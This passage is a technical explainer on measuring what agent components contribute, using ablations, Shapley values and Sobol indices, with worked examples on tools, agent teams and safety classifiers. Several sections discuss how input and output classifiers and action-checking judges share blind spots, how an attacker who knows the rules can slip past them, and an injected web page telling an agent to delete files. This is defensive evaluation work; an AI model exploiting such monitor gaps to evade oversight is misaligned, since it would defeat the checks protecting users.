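Tools make a much larger difference on some tests with images. Chartography consists of 100 questions about specialized charts. BenchCAD requires the model to write code that reproduces a mechanical part from pictures, and GDP.pdf measures how well the model works with professional documents. For the first two, the tools were a cropping tool and a container in which the model could run code on the images. The Fable 5.2 figures come from thezvi's November review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

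| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 92 | 19 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.7 | 84.3 | 40.6 |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 83 | 8 |
| GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 | −0.3 |

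The gain from tools on Chartography fell by more than half between September and November. Fable 5.2 reads charts far better unaided, so its score drops less when the tools are missing. But the tools still fix a similar share of its failures, about 70% (19 of 27 points) compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 (43.6 of 57.4). An operator preparing for an outage needs the gain in points. The share of failures fixed is more useful for deciding whether the tools still work well with a new model.

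These pairs measure the whole set of tools at once, so they don't show whether the cropping tool or the code accounts for the difference in scores. They can also miss components that nobody calls a tool, such as text extraction, which can fail too. On the harder part of OfficeQA, a test on old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, measured 57.9% for Fable 5, the same underlying model, with the documents as images. The 9-point gap on 133 questions is within the margin of error, but Anthropic reports that reading the raw files substantially lowers the scores of all models.

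### Removing the components one at a time

Comparing scores with and without tools covers a handful of tools, but agent software can contain dozens of tools, instructions and processing steps. In *SHARP*, published in October 2026, Gao and colleagues tested how many of these an agent needs. They divided four agent systems into components and ran all the tests with one open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with its extended reasoning switched off.

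The researchers first ranked the components on a set of development tasks. For each component, they ran the system without it once on every task and recorded the score and the number of tokens. They then subtracted the median result for each task from each version's result, taking the median over all the versions that lacked one component rather than using the full system as the baseline. If 18 of 27 versions solve a task, the median is 1, and a version that fails the task gets a difference of −1.

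A paired t-test then shows whether a version's average difference is too large to be chance:

t = d / (s / √n),

where d is the average difference, s is its standard deviation across tasks and n is the number of tasks. If removing a component lowered the score with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less, Gao and colleagues protected it. They removed the unprotected components about three at a time, starting with those whose removal showed the least sign of raising token use. In a second strategy they swapped the two criteria, protecting components that saved tokens and removing the rest in order of their effect on the score.

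Finally, they ran the full system and the reduced versions, normally three times each, on held-out tasks that had played no part in the ranking. The table gives the scores for the first strategy. OpenHands answered general research questions from the GAIA test, and PaperQA2 answered questions about scientific papers. LIFE-harness handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and JIT agentfold did online shopping.

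| System | Components | Development tasks | Held-out tasks | Full system | Best reduced version | All components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 27 | 50 | 60 | 29.44% | 35.00% | 14.44% |
| PaperQA2 | 18 | 50 | 38 | 61.40% | 56.14% | 21.93% |
| LIFE-harness, airline | 44 | 30 | 20 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 78.33% |
| LIFE-harness, retail | 48 | 48 | 40 | 75.00% | 82.50% | 75.83% |
| JIT agentfold | 23 | 50 | 30 | 76.10% | 75.96% | 62.25% |

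OpenHands scored highest with 24 of its 27 components removed. This version kept only web search, page fetching and the ability to delegate work to other agents, and it used 27% fewer tokens than the full system. Removing those three as well lowered the score to 14.44%. PaperQA2 and JIT agentfold both scored highest with all their components. PaperQA2 beat its best reduced version by 5.3 points, while JIT agentfold beat its own by only 0.14 points.

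"All components removed" means different things in different rows. OpenHands and PaperQA2 lost all their tools and had to answer from what the model had learned in training. LIFE-harness kept the airline's and the shop's tools and rules and lost only extra checks, hints and reminders, so its small drops in performance are less surprising.

### Which differences exceed the noise

The margin of error depends on how much the versions' results vary from task to task and from run to run, which the published averages don't show. The next table therefore gives a low and a high margin. The low margin uses the variation assumed earlier for the invented assistant's search tool, including the run-to-run noise measured in Qwen Code. The high margin assumes that each version always solves or always fails a given task, and that using the same tasks for both versions doesn't reduce the margin of error.

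| Comparison with the full system | Change (points) | Low-noise margin | High-noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, 24 of 27 removed | +5.6 | ±6.5 | ±16.7 |
| OpenHands, all removed | −15.0 | ±6.5 | ±14.6 |
| PaperQA2, 3 of 18 removed | −5.3 | ±8.2 | ±22.1 |
| PaperQA2, all removed | −39.5 | ±8.2 | ±20.3 |
| LIFE-harness airline, all removed | −5.0 | ±11.3 | ±24.3 |
| LIFE-harness retail, all removed | +0.8 | ±8.0 | ±18.9 |

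Only the losses after removing everything from OpenHands and PaperQA2 exceed both margins. OpenHands' improvement to 35.00% could easily be chance, particularly since that is the highest score among eight partly reduced versions. PaperQA2's lead over its nearest reduced version could also be chance.

It is still fair to conclude from the OpenHands result that most of these components can be removed without a large loss on GAIA, but not that removing them improves the agent. None of the eight versions scored below the full system, which would be unlikely if the removed components mattered much on these tasks. However, all eight comparisons use the same full-system score, which may have been low by chance. For the airline, even the low-noise margin allows a loss of 16 points, so 20 tasks are too few to show that the checks and hints are redundant.

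LIFE-harness in the shop shows how misleading a single trial can be. With one trial per task, Gao and colleagues' full system scored 67.5% and the version with everything removed scored 85.0%. Averaged over three trials, the scores were 75.00% and 75.83%, so the gain from removing everything fell from 17.5 points to 0.83.

### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking used one trial on 30 to 50 tasks. Suppose two versions disagree on 15% of tasks. Removing a component would then have to lower the score by about 13 points with 50 tasks, or about 16 points with 30, for this test to detect the drop 80% of the time. A component that adds 3 points, like the hypothetical assistant's search tool, would be protected only about 14% of the time. For most of the components ranked as unimportant, the test was too small to show whether they matter.

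The threshold also produced some odd decisions. The averages and p-values for OpenHands are enough to calculate how many tasks each removal lost and gained compared with the median.

| Component removed | Tasks lost | Tasks gained | p-value | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 12 | 4 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Page fetching | 3 | 0 | 0.042 | Yes |
| Terminal | 9 | 4 | 0.084 | No |

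Removing the terminal caused a larger net loss of tasks than removing delegation, but only delegation was protected. A t-test is also a poor approximation when so few task outcomes change. A one-sided exact McNemar test gives p-values of 0.063 for delegation and 0.125 for page fetching, so only web search would pass. No component would pass with a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests.

Using the median as the reference adds a bias. If every version solves an easy task 80% of the time, the median of 48 versions is almost certainly 1, so versions appear to lose 0.2 on that task on average even though no component matters. Hard tasks have the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancelled out for OpenHands, but most of the shop's tasks were easy. The shop's median reference corresponds to a score of 85.4%, while the 48 versions averaged 78.8%. Thirteen components qualified for protection,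 whereas chance alone would produce two or three in an unbiased test. Removing those 13 as well raised the score on the held-out tasks from 72.50% to 75.83%, so they may have had no real effect.

The development tasks also differed from the held-out ones. OpenHands versions that lacked one component solved about 60% of the development tasks, while the full system solved 29% of the held-out ones. A tool that isn't needed for easy tasks can be necessary for harder ones. Gao and colleagues also compared two removal orders of their own but no random order, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. The held-out tests are the stronger part of the study because they measure the combined effect of all the removals, including small losses that the ranking missed.

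### Removals that save tokens and removals that waste them

An instruction can add more tokens than its own text contains, because the agent may do extra work to follow it. JIT agentfold is instructed to look for cheaper alternatives. In one task, it had already put the right five products in the cart, but then made 26 more searches and looked up 26 more product pages without changing its choice. Without the instruction, it bought the same products at the same price with 14 model calls instead of 43 and 74% fewer tokens.

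Unused components add a fixed number of tokens to every model call. In one task, OpenHands had to count certain books in a PDF. It used two terminal commands and three model calls, with or without the extra components. The full system gave the model descriptions of 64 skills it didn't need. Removing these descriptions, the file editor and the guidance on version control cut the input to the first call from 19,706 tokens to 12,953.

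Removing even a short instruction can greatly reduce an agent's performance. JIT agentfold's prompt includes an example of the format the agent must use for each step. Removing the example lowered the score on the development tasks from about 72% to 50.8% and more than doubled token use, by far the clearest effect of any instruction in that system. Removing general advice about the agent's role or planning made no detectable difference. This makes sense, because a model can't guess a format specific to one program but can probably plan without a reminder.

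How much an agent needs its instructions also depends on the model. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice from Anthropic that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that developers should consider removing them if the model does better without them. An operator who changes models should therefore repeat the tests on instructions first, because instructions are easy to remove and their old test results are the least likely to hold.

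Removing a component can increase token use, as it did in PaperQA2. Without the component that selects relevant passages from the papers it has found, the system summarizes every passage. This version used 541,000 tokens per task on the development tasks, compared with about 300,000 for the median version. Removing the agent's guidance on its progress and when to stop raised the figure to 1.2 million. On the held-out tasks, the version that used the most tokens had only three components left. It used 5.9 million tokens per task, nearly five times as many as the full system, and got every question wrong. With no components, PaperQA2 answered 21.93% of the questions correctly with about 600 tokens.

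The largest gain in the study came from removing PaperQA2's completion tool, which only ends the run. Without it, the system used about a million tokens per task but solved 80% of the development tasks. No other version solved more than 42%, and the difference is far larger than the noise. The system probably did better because an agent that can't end the run gathers more evidence before its last answer, which suggests that the normal version stops too early. Gao and colleagues didn't test this removal by itself on held-out tasks, so the result needs confirming. An operator who looked only at token use would have kept the tool and missed a possible improvement.

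### Safeguards that ordinary tasks rarely need

Several components in *SHARP* are meant to prevent mistakes. The airline system checks that a changed booking keeps its origin and destination, and that the legs of a new booking connect. Removing either check made no difference on any of the 30 development tasks compared with the median, perhaps because neither had anything to block. Both ended up among the removable components.

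Suppose 2% of requests would break a rule, and the model, which still has the rule in its instructions, wrongly carries out a tenth of them. The check then matters in 0.2% of requests, and the chance that a set of 30 ordinary tasks contains no such case is

0.998³⁰ ≈ 94%.

Writing 200 requests that all break the rule is more efficient than adding more ordinary tasks. The version without the check should wrongly carry out about 20 of these requests, which is easy to see.

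The score can also fail to reflect the harm from removing a component. In the shopping test, unwanted extra products in the cart did not lower the score, so a component that prevents them would look useless. GAIA counts only correct final answers, so OpenHands could lose its instructions on security policy and on judging how risky an action is without scoring lower. That wouldn't show what the agent would do if a web page contained an instruction to delete a user's files.

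An operator who wants simpler agent software should remove a few components at a time and compare the reduced system with the full one on enough held-out tasks to rule out a loss that would matter. The operator should not rank checks and safety instructions by their effect on average success, but can decide whether to keep them after testing the system with and without them on the rare requests they are meant to stop.

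## Testing components that can cover for each other

When Gao and colleagues took web search away from the agent OpenHands, it reached the web through its browser instead. Removing one component can't show how much an agent needs the web if another component can do the same job. The evaluator has to test combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of components.

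### How much the two classifiers overlap

The invented assistant has an input classifier and an output classifier, each of which blocks 90% of harmful requests on its own. The harm rate with both running depends on how often they miss the same requests.

| Classifiers present | Harm rate if they miss the same requests | Harm rate if their misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
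| One | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 0.2% |

If the classifiers miss exactly the same requests, removing either one leaves the harm rate at 2%. An operator who tested only single removals might conclude that neither classifier matters and switch off both, which would raise the harm rate to 20%. If their misses are independent, removing one from the full system raises the harm rate by 1.8 points, while adding one to an unprotected model lowers it by 18 points.

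The pairwise interaction measures how far the joint effect of two components departs from the sum of their separate effects. Write v(S) for the harm prevented by a set S of classifiers, in percentage points, so that v(neither) is 0. The interaction is

I = v(both) − v(input only) − v(output only) + v(neither).

If the components miss the same cases, the interaction is 18 − 18 − 18 + 0 = −18. If their misses are independent, it is 19.8 − 18 − 18 + 0 = −16.2. A negative interaction means the components can cover for each other.

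Components that depend on each other have a positive interaction. Suppose the assistant's search tool returns only links, and a separate tool opens the pages. The 3-point gain in accuracy requires both tools, so the interaction is +3. Removing either tool loses all 3 points, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to 6 points, twice what the tools contribute together. Removing one component at a time therefore understates the importance of components that cover for each other and double-counts the contribution of components that depend on each other.

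The interaction is strongly negative even when the two classifiers' misses are independent, because the first classifier leaves little harm for the second to prevent. The interaction is therefore a poor test for shared blind spots. A better test is the share of one classifier's misses that the other catches, which is 0% if both miss the same cases and 90% if their misses are independent.

Shared blind spots weaken the usual case for adding more checks, because extra checks don't help with a request that all of them miss. That case is defense in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as having several protections, so that safety holds even if some of them fail.

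Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database, miss the same action. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

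That judge missed 59 actions. The rules caught 52 of them and the other judge caught 30, so the rules were the better addition, although they were less accurate alone than the other judge. Yang also tested an extra set of rules for cloud services. These rules cut the rule layer's own misses by at least a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

The comparison favors the rules because 473 of the 560 actions came from collections that developers had used to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 53% of the other 87 actions. No one adapted their attacks to the checks, either, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

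An operator's logs don't show how much the input and output classifiers overlap, because a request that the input classifier blocks never reaches the output classifier. In a closed test, the evaluator can have both classifiers score every request and answer without blocking anything. A single run gives the harm rate with both classifiers, with each one alone, and with neither. This works only for components that do nothing but pass or block, since a tool or an instruction changes what the rest of the system does.

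### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. A component's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that component is added, averaged over every order in which the components could be added one at a time.

The two classifiers can join in two orders, with the model present throughout. If they miss the same requests, a classifier prevents 18 points of harm when it joins first and none when it joins second:

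(18 + 0) / 2 = 9 points each.

If their misses are independent, the value is

(18 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.9 points each.

For n components, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain component i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the result as a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions to every possible subset.

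The Shapley values always add up to the effect of all the components together, here 18 or 19.8 points. A component that changes nothing in any combination gets zero, as the search tool does for harm. A redundant component gets a nonzero value because it helps whenever the component that duplicates it is absent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three agents that produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's leave-one-out effect is 0 because the other two still supply the answer, but its Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7.

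### The number of combinations

Each additional component doubles the number of combinations. OpenHands' 27 components have 2²⁷ subsets, about 134 million, and testing each on only 50 tasks would take 6.7 billion runs. Evaluators therefore test a small selection of the subsets.

| Design for 27 components | Versions to run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system and every single removal | 28 | Any components that cover for each other |
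| The same, plus every pair removed | 379 | Sets of three or more that cover for each other |
| Every combination of six groups | 64 | Differences within a group |
| Every subset | 134,217,728 | Only what the tasks don't cover |

Testing pairs isn't always enough. If three classifiers catch the same requests, removing any two changes nothing, and harm increases only when all three are removed. Pair tests also need more data, because an interaction is calculated from four measured rates, while the effect of removing one component is calculated from two. If all versions are equally noisy, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single removal effect takes about twice as many tasks per version.

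Grouping components is usually the better choice when the evaluator can guess which ones do the same job. The evaluator could put all the safety classifiers in one group and all the tools that reach the web in another, remove one whole group at a time, and test individual members only if removing their group changes the results. Poorly chosen groups can still hide redundancy, for example if the web group leaves out the terminal, which can also download pages. The evaluator can also estimate Shapley values by randomly sampling component orders instead of running every subset.

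A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to test four components in 8 versions instead of 16. It included the versions with none, two or all four components present, so each component was on in half of them. This design separates a component's average effect from the pairwise interactions, but it can't separate all the interactions from one another. It also omits the leave-one-out versions, which have exactly three components. The researchers ran three extra versions, including the three-component one they expected to do best.

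Sometimes one run per component is enough. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for 18 models that solve programming problems, counting a group as successful if any member solves the problem. This took 15,840 results, one per model for each of 880 problems, without testing all 262,144 subsets of the models. The same method works for classifiers that only pass or block.

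### All 32 combinations of five agent components

With five components, it is practical to test all 32 combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) did this for an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The components were blocks of instructions for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100, along with leave-one-out effects calculated from Liu's scores.

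| Component | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +17.7 | +18.3 |
| Structured reasoning | +2.8 | +6.8 |
| Reflection | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Memory | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Planning | −2.9 | −0.3 |

The two methods rank the components in the same order except for the last two. Adding planning to tool use alone lowers the score by 8 points, but adding it to the other four components lowers it by only 0.3. A developer starting with a simple agent should probably leave planning out, while one who already has all five components would gain almost nothing by removing it.

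These Shapley values are exact in that they include every combination of components, but they depend on one run of 100 questions. In that run, removing memory from the full system raised the score by 4.4 points, but over ten repetitions it lowered the score by 0.7 points. The large value for tool use is partly an artifact, because the tool instructions contain the command for submitting an answer, so versions without those instructions lacked the command.

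Liu found that some reduced version matched or beat the full system in every setting tested, but the best of many noisy scores will often beat the full system's by chance. Over ten repetitions, tool use alone averaged 23.3 and the full system 17.7, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The full system's disadvantage seems to fade with stronger models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 39.6 and the full system 39.8.

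### CapaBench

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, introduced CapaBench, which they describe as the first use of Shapley values to measure the modules of a language-model agent. The agent has four modules, which plan, reason about the current situation, choose actions and reflect on mistakes. A weak model, Llama3-8B, initially runs all four. The researchers then substituted a stronger model in every possible combination of modules, 16 in all, and measured success on more than 1,500 tasks. No module is ever removed, so each Shapley value measures the benefit of upgrading a module.

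The table gives the results in percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The four values add up to the total gain, apart from rounding.

| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |
| Solving math problems | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Using an operating system | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
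| Online shopping | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 6.2 |

The action module accounts for most of the gain in theorem proving, where it has to write formally correct steps, and the reasoning module accounts for most of the gain in operating system tasks. Using a better model for reflection barely helped on any task, though the agent may still need reflection. The researchers suggest that a model reviewing its own errors without new information often can't find their cause.

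The paper also repeats the robot-control test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model and checks how many pairs of models keep their order. For the reasoning module 92% of pairs did, but for the reflection module only 58% did. Random rankings would give 50%. The paper reports an overall figure of 85%, but the rates for the four modules average 77%.

Yang and colleagues assembled agents by choosing, for each module, the model with the highest Shapley value. On shopping, the assembled agent scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On math, it scored 83.8%, compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B alone. Neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. Mixed results are unsurprising, because the researchers had measured each module alongside modules run by the same model or by Llama3-8B, never in the combinations used in the assembled agents.

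### Four ways of testing a team of agents

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu and colleagues compared the methods of calculating importance and the kinds of change to measure. They built teams of GPT-5.4 agents for four benchmarks: PlanCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; WorkBench, a set of office tasks; BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The four or five workers in each team worked separately, as peers, under an orchestrator, or under an orchestrator while also talking to each other.

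The researchers removed agents, replaced their model with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave them prompts improved by an automatic optimizer. They also asked a language model to predict the effect of removing an agent. For each kind of change, they used 100 tasks to calculate every agent's importance, then applied the change to the highest-ranked agents and tested the result on 200 other tasks.

An agent's importance depended heavily on whether it was removed or only had its prompt or model changed. In LiveCodeBench, only one agent, the coder, could edit the program. When the workers had no orchestrator, removing the coder had a Shapley value of −62 to −64 points, but improving its prompt was worth only 2 to 3. Removing an orchestrator had a value of −16 to −34 points, while replacing its model changed the result by between −4 and +3. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it could usually run on a weaker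 model.

Testing improvements therefore gave the best ranking for choosing an agent to improve. When the researchers optimized a single agent's prompt, average success was 48.0% if they chose the agent by the leave-one-out effect of a better prompt, and 44.2% if they chose it by Shapley values for removal, the method of an earlier project. The leave-one-out method was simpler and used 12% fewer tokens, and it did better because it measured the change the researchers were about to make. Shapley values for better prompts raised success slightly further, to 49.1%, but the leave-one-out method used 79% fewer tokens.

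### Where leave-one-out was enough

Leave-one-out requires testing the full team plus one version per agent, so a team of six needs seven versions. Shapley values require testing all 63 possible teams. Across the benchmarks and kinds of change, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. For removals on BrowseComp-Plus, it cost $1,857, compared with $4,165 for Shapley values.

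The leave-one-out and Shapley methods ranked the agents similarly. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.82 for removal and 0.66 for replacement. To compare the rankings in practice, the researchers changed the highest-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and averaged success over all these steps. This average was typically 38%, and it was only 0.4 percentage points lower with the leave-one-out rankings than with the Shapley rankings. The largest gap in any setting was 4 points.

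Part of this agreement arose because many teams had one indispensable agent, such as the coder or an orchestrator, which any method would rank first. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with that agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values agreed less when agents had duplicate roles. Two WorkBench agents had the same job, handling customer records and email, so the full team gained nothing from having both. Leave-one-out gave most of the team's agents a value near zero, while the Shapley values included what they contributed to smaller teams. For removals, the correlation fell to 0.50 when the agents worked separately and to 0.10 when they worked as peers. A second test with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave 0.36 and 0.10. Noise may explain some of the drop, since a ranking of five agents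 with nearly equal effects can easily change.

Operators can reasonably use leave-one-out to rank agents with distinct jobs. It isn't a safe way to decide which protections to drop, because developers often add safety classifiers so that one can catch what another misses. When testing such classifiers, the evaluator should also remove the whole group together.

### Asking a model to imagine the removal

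An evaluator can ask a language model how a task would have ended without one of the agents, instead of rerunning the system without that agent. Covering every possible PlanCraft team cost about $7 with this method and $264 with actual reruns, averaged over the four arrangements.

The predictions were unreliable. On individual PlanCraft tasks they were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. Lu and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 for teams of peers but −15.6 for teams under an orchestrator. The more capable GPT-5.4 did worse on both, scoring −10.2 and −39.5.

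The R² values are extremely negative partly because the teams' real scores were all about the same, which makes R² fall sharply with even a moderate error. But the errors were also large. The researchers tried a detailed scoring guide, self-criticism and a majority vote over three predictions. For teams with an orchestrator, these versions still overestimated average success by 43 to 47 percentage points, when the true average was 11 to 15%.

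Predictions were most accurate where the answer was obvious. When LiveCodeBench agents worked separately, every model predicted that a team without its coder would fail, and R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. In the other settings, removing an agent changes the messages the others receive and so what they do next, which means the models have to predict a conversation that never took place. Their optimism also makes the predictions risky for planning, because an operator who believed them would expect the system to cope with losses that actually break it.

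### Different rankings for accuracy and ethics

In their audit of MDTeamGPT, the team of medical agents, the same researchers switched one agent at a time from GPT-5-mini to Qwen 3.5 27B. They scored the team on 100 questions about diagnosis and treatment and 200 about medical ethics.

The two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialist's model lowered medical accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

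The ethics results are more reliable than the accuracy results. On 100 questions, a 1-point change in accuracy is one question, so the order of agents with such small effects is mostly noise, as is any apparent reversal that depends on that order. Still, an operator who ranked the agents by accuracy alone would have had no reason to check the specialist's effect on ethics. Components need a separate ranking for each measure that matters, because a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of safety if the measures were averaged into one score.

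### The dispute over averaging

Critics object that Shapley values average over systems nobody would deploy. When the two classifiers' misses are independent, 9 of each classifier's 9.9 points come from adding it to a model with no classifiers, which a careful operator would never run. The average also barely reflects what matters most to that operator, the full system's harm rate. That rate is ten times higher when both classifiers miss the same requests than when their misses are independent, but each classifier's Shapley value only falls from 9.9 points to 9.

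*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a short proof of this objection. If two models always give the same response and either is enough for a payoff of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, so you can't tell from the values that one of them is redundant. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) collects criticisms from research on explaining individual predictions. One is that Shapley values may not reflect what users want to know about deployed models, and another is that people who used a model to process alerts did no better when they also saw its Shapley values.

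Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that components won't always run as part of the full system, because classifiers go down, operators retire components, and developers reuse them in other products. Two identical classifiers each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, which could lead an operator to remove both. Shapley values of 9 points each would show the operator that together they prevent a lot of harm. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* makes a related point about systems that learn which model to send each task to. The share of work a model receives and its Shapley value describe different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean either is wrong.

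Both sides are right, but about different decisions. An operator preparing for the loss of one classifier needs the leave-one-out effect, while an operator considering retiring both needs the result of removing both, which neither the leave-one-out effects nor the Shapley values alone provide. With two or three components, publishing the result for every combination, as in the table of harm rates above, is best because readers can calculate any other measure from those results.

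With more components, the evaluator can keep the averaging but choose realistic weights. Lu and colleagues treat the weights as part of the question being asked, and both leave-one-out and the Shapley value are special cases of their formula. Suppose the output classifier is down 1% of the time and lets requests pass unchecked while it is. If the classifiers' misses are independent, having the input classifier prevents on average

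0.99 × 1.8 + 0.01 × 18 ≈ 1.96 points

of harm. If they miss the same requests, it prevents

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 points.

These averages differ by a factor of about eleven, while the Shapley values of 9.9 and 9 are nearly the same. The averages also credit the input classifier for covering the output classifier's outages, which leave-one-out ignores. But they assume the input classifier is still running when the output classifier fails, which would be wrong if both ran on the same server.

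## Estimating dependence with Monte Carlo simulation

Systems with many components have too many combinations to test, and some outages are too rare to wait for. Monte Carlo simulation instead draws many random cases and averages the results. An evaluator can randomly draw the order in which components join the system, the set of components that are running, or the values of uncertain parameters in a risk model.

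### Random orders for Shapley values

An exact Shapley value averages over every order in which the components could join. The 27 components of the agent OpenHands have more than 10²⁸ orders, but a random sample of them is enough for an estimate:

1. Shuffle the components into a random order.
2. Run a task with none of them present.
3. Add the components one at a time in that order, and run the task again after each addition.
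4. Record how much each addition changed the result.
5. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes for each component.

One order of n components takes n + 1 runs and gives one observation for each component. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains that the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Mann and Shapley used this kind of sampling in 1960 to study voting in the US electoral college. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with proposing it in 2009 for cooperative games in general.

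In the invented assistant, a classifier prevents 18 points of harm when it joins first and 1.8 points when it joins second, if the two classifiers' misses are independent. The average is 9.9 points and the standard deviation is 8.1, so after 100 random orders the standard error is 8.1/√100, or about 0.8 points. Pairing each order with its reverse would remove this error, because every pair contains one 18 and one 1.8. With more than two components, pairing usually reduces the error without removing it.

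Testing each order on a single task adds more noise. The assistant's search tool fixes 6% of tasks and spoils 3%, a net gain of 3 points. With 128 orders and a new task for each, the standard error of that gain is about 2.6 points, so the test could easily miss it. Detecting it reliably takes about 780 orders, which is also the number of paired tasks an ordinary removal test needs. With 27 components, each order takes 28 runs, so 780 orders take 21,840 runs. Running the full system and all 27 single removals on 780 tasks takes the same number. Sampled Shapley values therefore need not take more runs than leave-one-out effects, although they need extra orders if a component's effect depends heavily on which others are present.

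In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) used 128 orders to find which inputs a robot needs in each phase of a task. The robot's model received four inputs, namely images from two cameras, a reading of the robot's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a component. Half of the tasks had five phases and so 20 components, and each of these tasks took 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs instead of about a million. They checked the method on artificial games with known Shapley values, where 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

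They also compared the sampled Shapley values with leave-one-out effects on the robot tasks. Removing the top-ranked inputs reduced success by about the same amount with either ranking. Keeping *only* the top-ranked inputs preserved more success with the Shapley ranking (0.104 against 0.017), though both scores are low. Leave-one-out effects are measured by removing one input from the full system, so it makes sense that they are worse for choosing which few inputs to keep.

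*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) sampled sets of tools instead of orders. An agent with 8 tools needed about 130 runs, rather than the 256 required to test every set. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the tool needed for a question scored 0.53 on average, and irrelevant tools scored 0.07. But the method tests a fixed share of all possible sets, so the number of runs still doubles with each new tool. Testing half the sets for 27 tools would take about 67 million runs. The scores also measure how similar the answer is to the full system's answer, not whether it is correct. A tool that introduces a mistake can get a high score because removing it changes the answer.

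### Sobol indices

An evaluator can also switch each component on or off at random and ask how much of the variation in the result is due to each one. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', give the answer as shares of the variance. Write Y for the result and Xᵢ for the state of component i. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that component i explains alone. The total index is

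Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

which adds every interaction that involves component i. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, describe the usual division of labor. Analysts rank inputs by the first-order index and use the total index to find inputs that don't matter, since a total index of zero means that an input has no influence even in combination with others.

Suppose each of the assistant's two classifiers is present half the time, independently of the other. The harm rates of 20%, 2%, 2% and 0.2% are then equally likely, with a mean of 6.05% and a variance of 65.4 squared points. The harm rate averages 11% without the input classifier and 1.1% with it. Each of these averages is 4.95 points from the mean, so the first-order index is

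4.95² / 65.4 ≈ 37%.

The output classifier has the same index. The remaining 25% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two classifiers, so each classifier's total index is about 63%. The total indices add up to 125% because each one includes the interaction.

With more components, the evaluator can estimate the indices from a sample:

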